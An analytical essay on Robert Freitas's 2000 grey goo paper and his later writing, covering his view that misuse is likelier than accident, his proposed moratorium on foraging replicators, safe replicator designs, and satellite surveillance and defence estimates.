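# Robert Freitas's policy recommendations on dangerous nanoreplicators and the Foresight Guidelines

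## The danger Freitas analysed, and why he thought misuse likelier than accident

Molecular nanotechnology, which its supporters also call molecular manufacturing, is the proposed ability to build products by placing atoms and molecules exactly. Today's nanomaterials, by contrast, are fine powders and coatings that chemists make in bulk without choosing where any single atom goes. The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea of molecular nanotechnology to a general audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A machine that can position atoms could in principle build a copy of itself, and if every copy did the same, the population would double with each round. Such a machine is called a replicator. If it could also find its own materials and energy outdoors, its numbers would grow until the supply ran out or somebody stopped it.

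Drexler wrote that artificial bacteria tougher than real ones might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", and that this disaster "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". People in the field nicknamed the scenario grey goo.

Robert A. Freitas Jr. took up the warning in April 2000, when he was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. He had recently published the first volume of *Nanomedicine* (1999), a technical study of medical robots small enough to work inside the body. He had also co-edited an earlier NASA study of automation in space, which he still used for its theory of self-replicating systems. He was joining a public argument. That same month, the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*, urging researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, including nanotechnology. Joy's article is the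 first reference in Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Freitas said he wrote the paper because nobody had yet assessed the risks systematically.

The fear was older than Drexler's book. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey by Freitas and his Zyvex colleague Ralph Merkle, names the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the first scientists to voice it. In a 1972 lecture Dyson predicted self-reproducing machines that could end poverty or, if people used them unwisely, offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

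Freitas preferred the term global ecophagy, the eating of the world's ecosystems. He argued that replicators would consume living things because they would need a great deal of carbon. The machine designs of the time relied on diamondoid materials, which are stiff, carbon-rich solids similar to diamond. Carbon makes up about 23 percent of living matter by weight but only about 0.03 percent of crustal rock. Biomass could also serve as fuel, whereas ordinary rock holds very little energy that a small machine could use. He called a replicator that can feed on life "biovorous" and estimated that the smallest plausible one would contain about 70 million atoms. Starting from a single machine of that size, roughly 110 doublings would be enough to turn all the carbon in the biosphere into replicators. His proposals for surveillance depend on how fast and how visibly this could happen.

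The paper ends with three recommendations. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on artificial-life experiments in nonbiological hardware, by which he meant experiments with autonomous foraging replicators, machines that carry their own instructions and live off the natural environment. He wanted geostationary satellites to scan the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for fast-growing hotspots with no natural explanation. He also proposed a long-term research programme to develop the knowledge and equipment needed to counteract replicators that consume ecosystems.

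### The case against a pure accident

Freitas disagreed with Drexler on one point. He wrote in 2000 that machines capable of comprehensive ecophagy are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He explained briefly that such machines would not be easy to build and that designing them would require close attention to many complicated specifications. The rest of the argument is in the 2004 book and in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), an essay in which Freitas asked whether the technology was too dangerous to allow.

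Freitas's argument starts from how hard the machine would be to build. In both later texts he quotes, with evident approval, a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group. It gives five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package. Mobility would let the machine travel through the environment. A thin shell would keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals. Control would require a complete set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them, both on board. Metabolism would break down whatever chemicals the machine encountered into simple feedstock, and fabrication would turn the feedstock into new machinery.

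Freitas's figures from 2000 show how demanding each item is. For fabrication and control he assumed two manipulator arms of Drexler's design, each of four million atoms, plus a simple computer and supporting structure, for a total of 70 million atoms. That is about the mass of the smallest living cells, and Freitas found it hard to imagine that anything able to digest every kind of living matter could be much simpler. For the shell of an airborne replicator, he calculated that a core about 59 nanometres in radius would need a graphite shield some 215 nanometres thick to survive sunlight long enough to reproduce repeatedly. By his masses, the shield would make up about 99 percent of the machine. As for metabolism, the fastest-breeding bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, but even after billions of years of evolution they digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and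 acidity.

A machine that lacked any one of these capabilities would stop. Without metabolism, it would run out of parts as soon as it left its supply of prepared feedstock, and without a shell, sunlight or stray chemicals would wreck it. So an accident in a laboratory working on something else would have to produce several missing capabilities at once, all compatible with one another.

Freitas qualified this. He thought the highest near-term risk could come from fairly simple replicators with a single behaviour, living on one uniform, energy-rich material that also spreads them around. His example was tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, which vehicles bring into contact all over the world. Such a replicator would need a far less versatile metabolism, and traffic would spread it, so the argument from difficulty applies to it less strongly. It could not eat the biosphere (road asphalt comes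 to about 0.6 percent of the mass of all living things), but it could do a great deal of harm.

The next premise is that no useful product needs the full combination. Freitas and Merkle argue that replication can stay inside a factory. A medical robot gains nothing from being able to copy itself in the bloodstream, because a factory can make as many as the patient needs, a doctor can inject them, and leaving out the copying machinery makes each one smaller and simpler. A nanofactory, a larger machine full of tiny fabricators, doesn't need the full combination either. Its fabricators go inert when someone unplugs them or takes them out. Drexler had come to much the same view by 2004, in a paper with Chris Phoenix. The Center saw "essentially no military and no commercial value" in grey goo.

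Freitas's own examples weaken this premise. In the 2006 essay he lists replicators that people already use for profit, including bacteria that clean up oil spills and microorganisms that extract metals from ore, to show that humanity has long lived with replicators and managed the risk. But these examples also show that a replicator that feeds in the open can have paying customers. A mechanical version of an oil-eating bacterium would need most of the five capabilities, and a company might build one for ordinary commercial reasons rather than as a weapon. Freitas does not discuss this case, though he concedes that somebody may build a machine even if it is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary.

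If the machine is hard to build and useless to its builder, it will appear, in the words of the 2000 paper, "only after a lengthy period of purposeful focused effort". The Center went further, writing that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident at any point. Freitas quoted that phrase, but his own wording was more cautious. He wrote "highly unlikely", which does not rule out an accident, and "solely by accident", which limits the claim to accidents with no deliberate work behind them. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, similarly said that someone would have to design such machines deliberately, but it was more doubtful about feasibility, calling it highly uncertain whether anyone could make them at all.

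### The exception for artificial life

In 2000, Freitas allowed an exception that the Center did not. He wrote that biovorous replicators could also emerge from deliberate experiments "aimed at creating general-purpose artificial life, perhaps by employing genetic algorithms". A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. The experimenter generates many variants of a design, keeps those that score best on some test, makes new variants from the survivors, and repeats.

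The exception matters because difficulty is a safeguard only when an engineer has to solve every problem deliberately. Selection can produce solutions that nobody specified, and if the test rewards survival and reproduction in varied surroundings, it rewards the capabilities on the Center's list. An experimenter who wanted only robust artificial organisms could end up with a forager. This is also why Freitas's 2006 definition of an inherently safe replicator begins by requiring that the machine be unable to evolve or survive mutation, and that it take nothing from the living world.

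Freitas does not estimate how likely such an outcome would be. Selection in hardware can begin only once machines already copy themselves and pass on their variations, and a laboratory that had reached that stage would already have done much of the long, purposeful work. The exception therefore describes a danger that would arise late in the technology's development, in research that its practitioners had knowingly chosen. His proposed moratorium directly covers this kind of research.

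### Where accident shades into misuse

Freitas's claim is compatible with a catastrophe that ends in an accidental escape. If a biovorous replicator escaped from an evolution experiment of this sort, and nobody had meant to create or release it, most people would call that a laboratory accident, which is what Drexler had warned about. But the researchers would have set out to make artificial life, so the replicator would not have arisen "solely" by accident.

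The danger from hobbyists is harder to classify as misuse or accident. The Center named irresponsible hobbyists as a possible source of grey goo, arguing that the large number of computer viruses shows that some people find it irresistible to create and release things that copy themselves. In a note to this passage, Freitas draws on a 2004 report by the journalist Clive Thompson about people who write viruses. Skilled virus writers often publish their code without ever releasing the virus, and the people who do release it are frequently "script kiddies", teenagers or students with only a dim idea of how the program works. One Austrian programmer had put a tool on his website that asked the user a few questions and then produced a working malicious program.

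If replicators followed that pattern, the long effort needed to build one would protect the world only until someone first succeeded. After that, a person with little skill could release a copy, or a slightly altered version, while badly underestimating what it would do. That person would be acting deliberately but might not intend the scale of the damage. The Center classed this as "criminally irresponsible misuse", which seems legally right, but the causes resemble carelessness as much as malice.

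States may have little motive for what seems the clearest form of misuse, building a replicator as a weapon. The Center thought grey goo would be nearly worthless to an army and of limited use to terrorists, though it could be used for blackmail. Phoenix and Drexler expected other nanotechnology weapons to be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. Freitas took the possibility more seriously. He gave malicious attack its own section in 2000, and in 2006 he wrote of rogue states that might build and deploy unsafe replicators. A weapons programme would also create a risk of accidents, since it would have to store and test prototypes that could leak.

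Each of these cases involves two separate decisions, whether to build a machine that can forage and whether to release it. Freitas gives good reason to think that such a machine would be built only if somebody wanted it, or something close to it. His argument establishes much less about release, so "misuse is likelier than accident" is a fair summary of his view only if misuse includes reckless construction as well as attack.

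### From "highly unlikely" to "less problematic"

Both the wording and the subject of this view changed between 2000 and 2006. In 2000 Freitas was writing about how biovorous replicators could come to exist. By 2004 he and Merkle were writing about new technologies in general, whose "least problematic danger" is "the risk of accident or malfunction". The 2006 essay described accident as "less problematic" than abuse.

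The later texts also give different reasons, based on incentives and emergency services. Engineers try to design products that work, and companies want to keep their customers and avoid liability suits. When accidents happen anyway, society responds in proportion to their scale. Freitas gives the example of fire, which people fight with an extinguisher in a kitchen, sprinklers in a hotel, the fire brigade at a burning building, and fleets of aircraft over a forest. He expects a similar range of responses to accidents in molecular manufacturing.

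This is a reasonable point about commercial products, but it applies poorly to the cases that matter most here, because hobbyists and researchers running evolution experiments have no customers to lose. Moreover, fire brigades learned their trade on a very large number of small fires. Freitas would reply that the defences have to be in place beforehand, as he recommended in 2000. He seems to have grown slightly less sure of the comparison. The 2004 book predicts that the emergency response to accidents "will be equally effective" in preserving life and property, while the otherwise similar sentence from 2006 has "may be". The essay also says that invasive species show how long the biosphere can take to adapt to new replicators, and that people may have to step in to prevent severe damage.

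Freitas does not give a probability for either abuse or accident in any of these texts. He judges abuse more likely because the machine is hard to build and no one stands to gain much from it. A government could not use this qualitative judgement to work out how much rarer accidents would be, or what share of a budget to spend on preventing them.

### The technology in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built a nanofactory or a replicator of the kind Freitas analysed. The nearest experimental work is on mechanosynthesis, which means moving reactive molecules into position so that they bond at a chosen spot. The main papers come from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, and Freitas and Merkle are co-authors. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, introduced a microscope in which tall molecules standing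 on a surface both image a flat silicon chip above them and react with it. They pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip in 27 of 28 trials. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported placing two-carbon units at chosen sites in 184 of 197 attempts. They arranged nine of the units in an X and extended some into chains of four carbon atoms. A month later Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reported that a redesigned molecule removed silicon atoms in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They also made structures by removing about ten atoms. *Mechanosynthesis*, a June 2026 overview for readers interested in cryonics, calls this substantial support for Drexler's claim that chemistry permits such control, but says clearly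 that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. The operations run one at a time in a cryogenic vacuum, use few types of reaction, and alter the tools with each use. The Nanofactory Collaboration, through which Freitas and Merkle have pursued this research, describes a development pathway published in 2025 as the first known attempt to set out a full experimental route to a working nanofactory. Of the five capabilities on the Center's list, the experiments so far touch only fabrication, and they start with molecules that chemists have already made.

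## The moratorium on self-replicating machines that forage

Freitas wanted a moratorium on "all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware". Artificial life can mean anything from computer programs that imitate evolution to cells made from scratch, so he narrowed it to "autonomous foraging replicators". He exempted software simulations because he considered them essential preparation, and the research on defences that he recommended would rely on them. He also exempted purely biological work because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, which are safety rules for research that joins genetic material from different sources, already covered it. He described these guidelines as "tacitly accepted worldwide".

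A simulated replicator is exempt from the moratorium because it isn't hardware, however faithfully the program models a real machine. An engineered bacterium that eats spilled oil copies itself, carries its own instructions and feeds outdoors, so it is exempt only because it is biological. A factory that builds a second factory from parts that people deliver is nonbiological hardware, but it is exempt because it does not forage, even if it runs for months without supervision.

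Freitas mainly had in mind a nanomachine that feeds on plants. Such a machine forages, and if it also carries its own plans, it is autonomous and the moratorium covers it. If an operator instead sent it every instruction by radio, it would do the same damage to the plants, but it would not be autonomous, and the 2000 wording would not clearly forbid it.

A hybrid, such as a living cell fitted with manufactured parts that it also copies, is harder to classify. Freitas exempted only "purely biological implementations", so a hybrid is not exempt. But it is unclear whether it counts as nonbiological hardware, since only part of it is nonbiological. The sensible reading is that the moratorium covers a hybrid if it forages, because otherwise a builder could escape the ban by adding one living component.

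The definition does not mention living matter. In the same paper, Freitas considered replicators that would be made from elements common in rock, such as silicon, aluminium and iron, run on sunlight and spread across the land. These would also count as foragers. In 1980, Freitas had worked for NASA on the idea of a self-copying factory on the Moon. Read literally, the definition would cover such a factory too if it ran without instructions from Earth, even though the Moon has no ecosystem to protect.

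### What researchers could still build

Freitas would still have allowed some forms of replication. He wrote that "inherently safe" ways of doing it were already well known, and gave the broadcast architecture as his example. Most designs for self-copying machines, from the mathematician John von Neumann's onwards, put a complete set of plans and the equipment to read them inside the machine. A broadcast design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, separates the part that builds from the part that computes. A central computer stores the plans, breaks them down into very simple steps, and transmits each step, for instance as a pulse of pressure, to many small constructors that carry it out. After enough steps, each constructor has built another that can respond to the same signal. All of them stop if the operator turns off the transmitter.

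Freitas and Merkle compare this arrangement to a living cell, where the nucleus holds the DNA and sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which assemble proteins. A constructor that stores no plans and has almost no computer is also smaller and simpler to make, and an operator can switch it to a new product by changing the signal. These advantages help the case for a moratorium, because a company that obeyed it would be giving up a harder design for an easier one.

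The vitamin architecture controls materials instead of information. The designer makes the replicator depend on at least one part or substance, the "vitamin", that it cannot make and that nature does not supply. People provide the vitamin, and when it runs out, copying stops, even if every other material is plentiful. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a molecular assembler might need as few as two kinds of input, acetylene and a single type of vitamin molecule. As a biological precedent, they cite a therapeutic gut bacterium from which researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. Outside the gut, the altered bacteria died within 72 hours. The gut supplies thymidine naturally, however, so this bacterium can live in any suitable gut. A machine whose vitamin exists only in a factory's storage tank would be much more tightly confined.

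The two methods work best together. A broadcast constructor that someone fitted with its own computer would still lack the vitamin it needs. If the vitamin leaked out of the factory, the constructor would still have no instructions.

In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle include these safeguards in a larger set of 137 replicator design properties, grouped under 12 headings. The properties include how far the machine controls itself, how many vitamin parts it needs, how many kinds of material it can use, and whether it goes out to collect parts or has them delivered. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has at least 285 transport systems for taking in substances, whereas a safe assembler might accept only one feedstock. Freitas and Merkle argue that designers can make a system inherently safe by restricting several properties at once, and they single out control, nutrition, mobility and resistance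 to change. A regulator could restrict the same properties, but someone would first have to decide which combinations are safe enough.

They also claim that a designer can make the probability of a malfunction as low as desired by adding safeguards. This is plausible only if the safeguards fail independently. A mistake in the shared design could disable several at once, and so could a person acting deliberately. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds (2003) thought built-in protections would probably prevent accidents but would only help to prevent abuse. If misuse is the more likely danger, as Freitas believed, safe design cannot replace a ban on unsafe machines.

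### From a moratorium to a legal prohibition

By 2004 the proposal had become stronger and wider. Freitas and Merkle wrote that nobody should design or build artificial self-replicating systems that are not inherently safe, and that national and international law should prohibit them, with legal and economic sanctions. In his 2006 essay Freitas changed "self-replicating" to "replication-capable", which also covers a machine, such as a nanofactory, that could copy itself but is used to make other things.

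The original moratorium banned only one class of replicator. The later rule bans every artificial replicator except those that pass a test of inherent safety. A machine fails the test if it can evolve or if it takes resources from living things. The later rule therefore bans radio-controlled machines that eat plants, which the original moratorium did not ban, regardless of who controls them.

But the new wording creates problems that the old one avoided. Freitas exempted simulations in 2000, but the later texts say that unsafe replicators should not even be "designed". An analyst who simulates a foraging replicator in enough detail to plan a defence against it has more or less designed one. The later texts also drop the explicit exemption for biology. Elsewhere in the 2006 essay, Freitas describes the bacteria that make human insulin as "artificial (engineered)" replicators. Bacteria mutate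 and evolve, so the rule, read literally, would outlaw a medicine he praises. He cannot have meant this, and he goes on to speak of "mechanical" replicators, but a statute would need to restore both exemptions.

Drexler came to support a prohibition too. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler explained that early writers had expected to need small self-copying machines because these seemed the obvious way to get the rapid growth in output that comes from factories making more factories. They argued that nanofactories could provide this growth without autonomous replicators, using equipment that cannot move about, live off natural resources or change by small mutations. They concluded that, since manufacturers would lose nothing, a ban on building "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine" was both possible and right. Freitas and Merkle quote this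 as a partial echo of the 2000 proposal.

The debate over mirror life makes the original moratorium's exemption for biology look weaker. The building blocks of proteins and DNA can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life builds these molecules from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic cell made from the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (*Science*, December 2024), the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned that such cells might evade immune systems and natural predators, and argued that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. A mirror bacterium could carry its own instructions and feed and multiply outdoors. Freitas wanted to forbid exactly this in machines, but his wording would exempt the bacterium as biology. He was relying on the NIH guidelines to deal with such organisms. According to Reynolds,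 those guidelines became official in 1976 for NIH-funded research, many companies follow them voluntarily, and later revisions reflected a view that the early fears were overblown. Such rules could not stop a privately funded laboratory that chose to ignore them. Mirror life also suggests caution about vitamin architectures. A mirror cell might survive on nutrients that have no handedness, even if other food were the wrong form for it, and Adamala and colleagues did not accept engineered containment as a sufficient reason to go ahead.

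### Joy's relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy's proposal, which he called relinquishment, was far broader. It meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because the products of all three might one day copy themselves. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until questions about its safety and social effects were answered. Merkle was willing to use Joy's word for the narrow class. Freitas and Merkle record his view that autonomous replicators that can function in a natural environment looked "like a fine thing to relinquish".

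Freitas and Merkle oppose a general ban because they expect attempts to block the research to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups who would otherwise be developing defences. If they are right, a ban would leave the world facing the weapons without the countermeasures. They add that it would also deprive the world of the medical, economic and environmental benefits.

Reynolds gives the fullest support for the first of these. A nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials, but in 2003 the main tools of nanotechnology were computers and scanning probe microscopes, which laboratories often built themselves. An inspector would have little to look for until the technology was well advanced. A ban broad enough to catch hidden work would have to cover much of chip-making and biotechnology and be almost perfect. He argued that stopping 99.999 percent of the research could be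 worse than stopping none, because the few rogue states that evaded the ban would have a monopoly.

Reynolds's historical example is less convincing. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he says that Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets led to German missiles falling on London "rather than the other way around". But those missiles came from a state weapons programme some seventy years later, when the two countries differed in many other ways. The example does illustrate that a national ban cannot restrain a foreign government.

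The sociologist James Hughes (2007) draws on better evidence, the record of arms control, in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. He took Joy's fears seriously, but he found that governments had never managed to ban a whole technology with valuable peaceful uses. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its bioweapons programme. Hughes also thought that a complete ban on work with dangerous pathogens would have held back vaccines and antibiotics against them.

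Joy answered the argument about defences by calling a worldwide shield against replicators "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". If he was right, a ban that slowed work on the shield would do less harm than Freitas supposed. Freitas and Merkle think Joy backed down in late 2003, when he spoke of the need to "give the good guys a head start". But this is not much of a retraction, because holding everyone else back is one way to give somebody a head start.

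### Whether the same arguments count against the narrow ban

The prediction that bans fail also applies to Freitas's own proposal. A hidden laboratory could break a narrow ban as easily as a broad one, and perhaps more easily. Reynolds warned that if governments banned only the construction of assemblers, much of the research leading up to them would stay legal and the last stages would continue in secret. Similarly, a moratorium on foraging replicators would let people openly develop better fabricators, onboard computers and protective coatings, so a violator would need to do only the final integration in secret.

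Freitas can reply that most of the difficulty lies in the final integration, for the reasons he gives against accidental grey goo, and that few people would want the result. A note to the 2006 essay contains a precedent for the second point. After a General Electric scientist patented an engineered oil-eating microbe in 1981, American authorities prohibited the use of such organisms outside sealed laboratories. This delayed the use of bacteria to clean oil spills for a few years, until scientists developed improved strains without genetic engineering. By the late 1980s these strains could clean spills at about a fifth of the cost of older methods. This lawful alternative removed much of the reason to break the rule.

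A failure of the narrow ban would also do less harm than a failure of a general one, because law-abiding countries would still have the rest of the technology and could use it to respond. If a general ban failed, only the violators would have molecular manufacturing. This seems to be the best reason for accepting Freitas's ban while rejecting Joy's.

The worry about slowing the defenders is weaker here, because the defensive machines that Freitas sketched in 2000 do not copy themselves. He wanted governments to manufacture them in advance. The moratorium could still hinder testing. A defender might want to test equipment on a real foraging replicator, as vaccine researchers need real pathogens, and the moratorium has no exception for this. Freitas apparently expected simulation to be enough. That is a strong assumption about a machine that nobody has ever built, although keeping working replicators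 for tests would create the risk of escape that the moratorium is meant to prevent.

Freitas and Merkle defend a selective ban by arguing that the law already treats safe and dangerous versions of a technology differently, according to their risk. Anyone can buy mild painkillers, but prescription drugs are heavily regulated and some narcotics are illegal for everyone. Highway flares are on general sale, while only military specialists may have high-yield plastic explosives. Paper aeroplanes need no permit, but treaties restrict intercontinental missiles to a handful of countries. Freitas and Merkle expect lawmakers to treat molecular manufacturing the same way, with light rules for safe products and a ban on the most dangerous ones.

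They concede that people break such laws. Addicts obtain narcotics, and some states have used poison gas or secretly sought nuclear weapons. They propose monitoring for violations and having defences ready. The comparison is weakest here, because a society can tolerate some illegal drug use and each offence does limited harm, while replicators released in a single violation could keep multiplying. The law could reduce the number of attempts, but protection against a successful one would have to come from early detection.

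Reynolds preferred modest regulation with a strong civilian industry, modeled on biotechnology. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers generally observed it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, drew up the rules that became the NIH guidelines. Reynolds accepted that a moratorium on some specific aspects of nanotechnology might be appropriate one day, so his disagreement with Freitas is partly about timing. Freitas wanted his moratorium to start immediately, years before anyone could violate it. Starting that early disrupts very little research, and it is easier to agree on a rule before any company or army has an interest in breaking it. The disadvantage is that legislators would have to define machines that nobody has seen, and the changes in Freitas's wording between 2000 and 2006 show how hard that is.

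Hughes welcomed professional self-regulation as a first step that could gain time, but thought it inadequate for dangers on this scale. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and enforce the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such system, and an attempt to add spot inspections failed in 2001 because the United States wanted to protect commercial secrets and confidential defence research. A moratorium on foraging replicators would probably meet the same objections, since its inspectors would need access to the world's most advanced nanotechnology laboratories.

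## Surveillance and defences

Freitas's other two recommendations, infrared surveillance from space and research on defences, are meant for when somebody breaks the ban. The surveillance would use geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and so can watch the same side of the planet day and night. They would look for hotspots and track the amount of living matter. Freitas thought this monitoring could begin with ordinary technology, perhaps as an extension of NASA's Earth Observing System, which already studied climate and land use.

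The research programme would start with threat analysis and numerical simulation, then move to the design of monitoring systems that could detect and respond quickly. It would also develop protocols for "identification friend or foe", a military term for telling one's own machines from the enemy's. Defensive nanorobots would come last. As molecular nanotechnology advanced, Freitas wanted direct sampling of land, sea and air for replicators. He also proposed monitoring greenhouse gases and taking images at many wavelengths to expose replicators that hid their heat.

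### Heat as the warning signal

Unconstrained replicators would leave almost no time to react. One of Drexler's manipulator arms would perform about a million operations a second, so Freitas estimated that a machine of 70 million atoms could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Its descendants would use up the carbon in the biosphere after about 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, which he rounded up to 10,000. (This is fewer than the 110 doublings given earlier because here each new part starts work as soon as it is finished.) Wind would take about a month to carry replicators around the world from a single site, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

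Waste heat is a much stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules, and he put the mass of the biosphere at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Over 10,000 seconds, that is nearly 300 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun. The replicators would have to work more slowly, because at that rate the heat would burn the biomass long before they had converted it.

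To find out by how much, Freitas treated the Earth as a surface that takes in a fixed amount of sunlight and radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The difference between the two is the power that replicators can release without making the planet any hotter. Dividing their waste heat by that power gives the shortest possible time for the last replication cycle:

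t = E ÷ [(2.8 × 10⁷) T⁴ − (1.75 × 10¹⁷)]

Here t is in seconds, E is the heat in joules and T is the temperature in kelvins. With sunlight alone the equation balances at about 281 K, so 285 K is roughly 4°C of warming. At 285 K the surface radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts, of which the replicators supply 10¹⁶. At that rate they would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds to release 5 × 10²³ joules, which is where Freitas's "20 months" comes from.

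Freitas says that the last cycle converts only the remaining half of the biosphere, but his table mistakenly uses the heat from converting all of it. With half the heat, the last cycle at 285 K takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds. Freitas also says that the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long as the last cycle, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. This brings the total back to about 20 months. At 300 K, however, he doubles a figure that already covers the whole biosphere and gets seven months, when the answer should be between three and four months.

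The total heat in the 20-month calculation also looks too large. Freitas puts the chemical energy in the biosphere at about 10²³ joules, a fifth of what the calculation requires. Sunlight captured by the replicators would not make up the difference, since the equation already counts it. If biomass is their only other fuel, they could burn all of it in about four months without raising the temperature above 285 K. Freitas notes that chemical energy alone might not be enough to turn all the carbon into machines, but burning the biomass would still destroy the biosphere.

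The replicators' efficiency matters even more. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might one day reduce the waste heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that level, the table gives 5 × 10⁴ seconds (14 hours) for the last cycle at 285 K, so the long warning depends on the replicators being inefficient. Freitas expected early ones to do little better than enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve. He estimated that plants and other photosynthesisers dissipate about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

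The programmer Hal Finney disputed both assumptions on an internet mailing list in May 2000. *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000) pointed out that the 20-month figure applies only to replicators that hold global warming to four degrees to escape notice, and that people would notice the loss of New York before they noticed the warming. An attacker who wanted stealth would also design for low waste heat, so Drexler's figure for machines built without that aim was the wrong one to use. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

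Robert Bradbury (2000), who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, replied within hours. He agreed that the 20-month scenario was unrealistic and said that the paper was meant to set limits. He did not concede the point about efficiency, arguing that reversible operations are slow and that he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. This objection applies to Finney's most extreme remark, that an optimal design could finish in as little as 76 seconds. That figure assumes arms moving a hundred times faster than in Drexler's design, and the faster motion would produce far more heat.

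But an efficient replicator wouldn't have to be fast. One that took a whole day to copy itself would be 864 times slower than Freitas's, and its population could still grow from 1 percent of its final size to its full size in a week. Bradbury argued more convincingly that turning living matter into machinery changes the light it reflects, however little heat the process gives off, which is a good reason for the images at many wavelengths that Freitas recommended.

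A satellite could detect local heating before the whole planet warmed. Freitas imagined a thin layer of replicators on foliage under a centimetre of still air. If they consumed the biosphere over six months, the temperature difference across that centimetre would be about 4°C, which he thought satellites could already detect. Local heating is a stronger argument for infrared surveillance than the rise in average global temperature, although cloud blocks the view and a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, would miss a very small outbreak.

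Replicators could also avoid detection by consuming biomass slowly. Freitas estimated that they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. An attack near that threshold might escape thermal detection, but it would take many years, and direct sampling could find it.

### Where heat is a poor guide

Sampling matters most where replicators could multiply before touching anything alive. Freitas considered a population that grows on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide at the bottom of the sea and then moves onto land. He calculated that a temperature change of one degree over 100 metres of water would reveal the population when it weighed only 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available to it. This is too optimistic, because he assumed that heat would spread only by conduction through still water, where a flow of 0.005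 watts per square metre would produce that change. By his own figure, ten times as much heat already rises through the Earth's crust without producing such a change, because seawater mixes. Replicators made from rock and powered by sunlight would also be hard to find by heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Freitas relied on soil samples there, and there would be time to collect them because the machines would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of life on land, even with ideal dispersal.

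Airborne replicators are the hardest case. Freitas used the name "aerovores" for replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which could take their materials from the atmosphere and run on sunlight. Because carbon dioxide is scarce in air, the smallest aerovore that could survive ultraviolet light for long enough would need about 46 minutes to copy itself. Ignoring travel time, he calculated that the descendants of one machine would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. Instruments of the time could detect a 1 percent change, which would leave about three and a half hours before all sunlight was blocked.

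"Full" is a simplification of what Freitas meant, which is the point at which the machines' combined cross-section equals the area of the Earth's surface. If the machines drifted at random, many would overlap and about 37 percent of direct sunlight would still get through.

Freitas proposed catching aerovores with a net around the whole planet. Governments would store 88 kilograms of non-replicating nanorobots at each of a million sites, about one per town. After launch, the robots would climb above the dust, and each would spread a patch of mesh about a tenth of a millimetre across, with holes too small for an aerovore to pass through. Together the patches would cover the Earth and sink through the atmosphere in about 24 hours.

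Freitas still expected the defenders to catch up, even though 24 hours is much longer than three and a half. Once the dust is thick enough to intercept all the sunlight, additional machines can only take light from the others. The population then stops growing exponentially and adds a constant mass each second. At that rate, it would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

Even at Freitas's constant growth rate, the aerovores would add another full sunlight-blocking load every 46 minutes. If the nets went up at the moment of detection, the replicators could build about 27 such loads before the first sweep ended. Each robot's bag is designed for one load, but Freitas calculated that the whole mesh, curled into a bag, could hold 28, so one sweep might barely be enough. He allowed for repeated sweeps and suggested that a filter with 10,000 times as much mesh could clean the atmosphere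 in about 15 minutes.

Earlier detection would help more. Chip factories already used monitors that could count ten dust particles in a cubic metre of air. Freitas thought that if engineers could make these monitors distinguish replicators from ordinary dust, the monitors might detect aerovores at less than a hundred-millionth of the full load. At the growth rate he assumed, that would extend the warning to about 14 hours.

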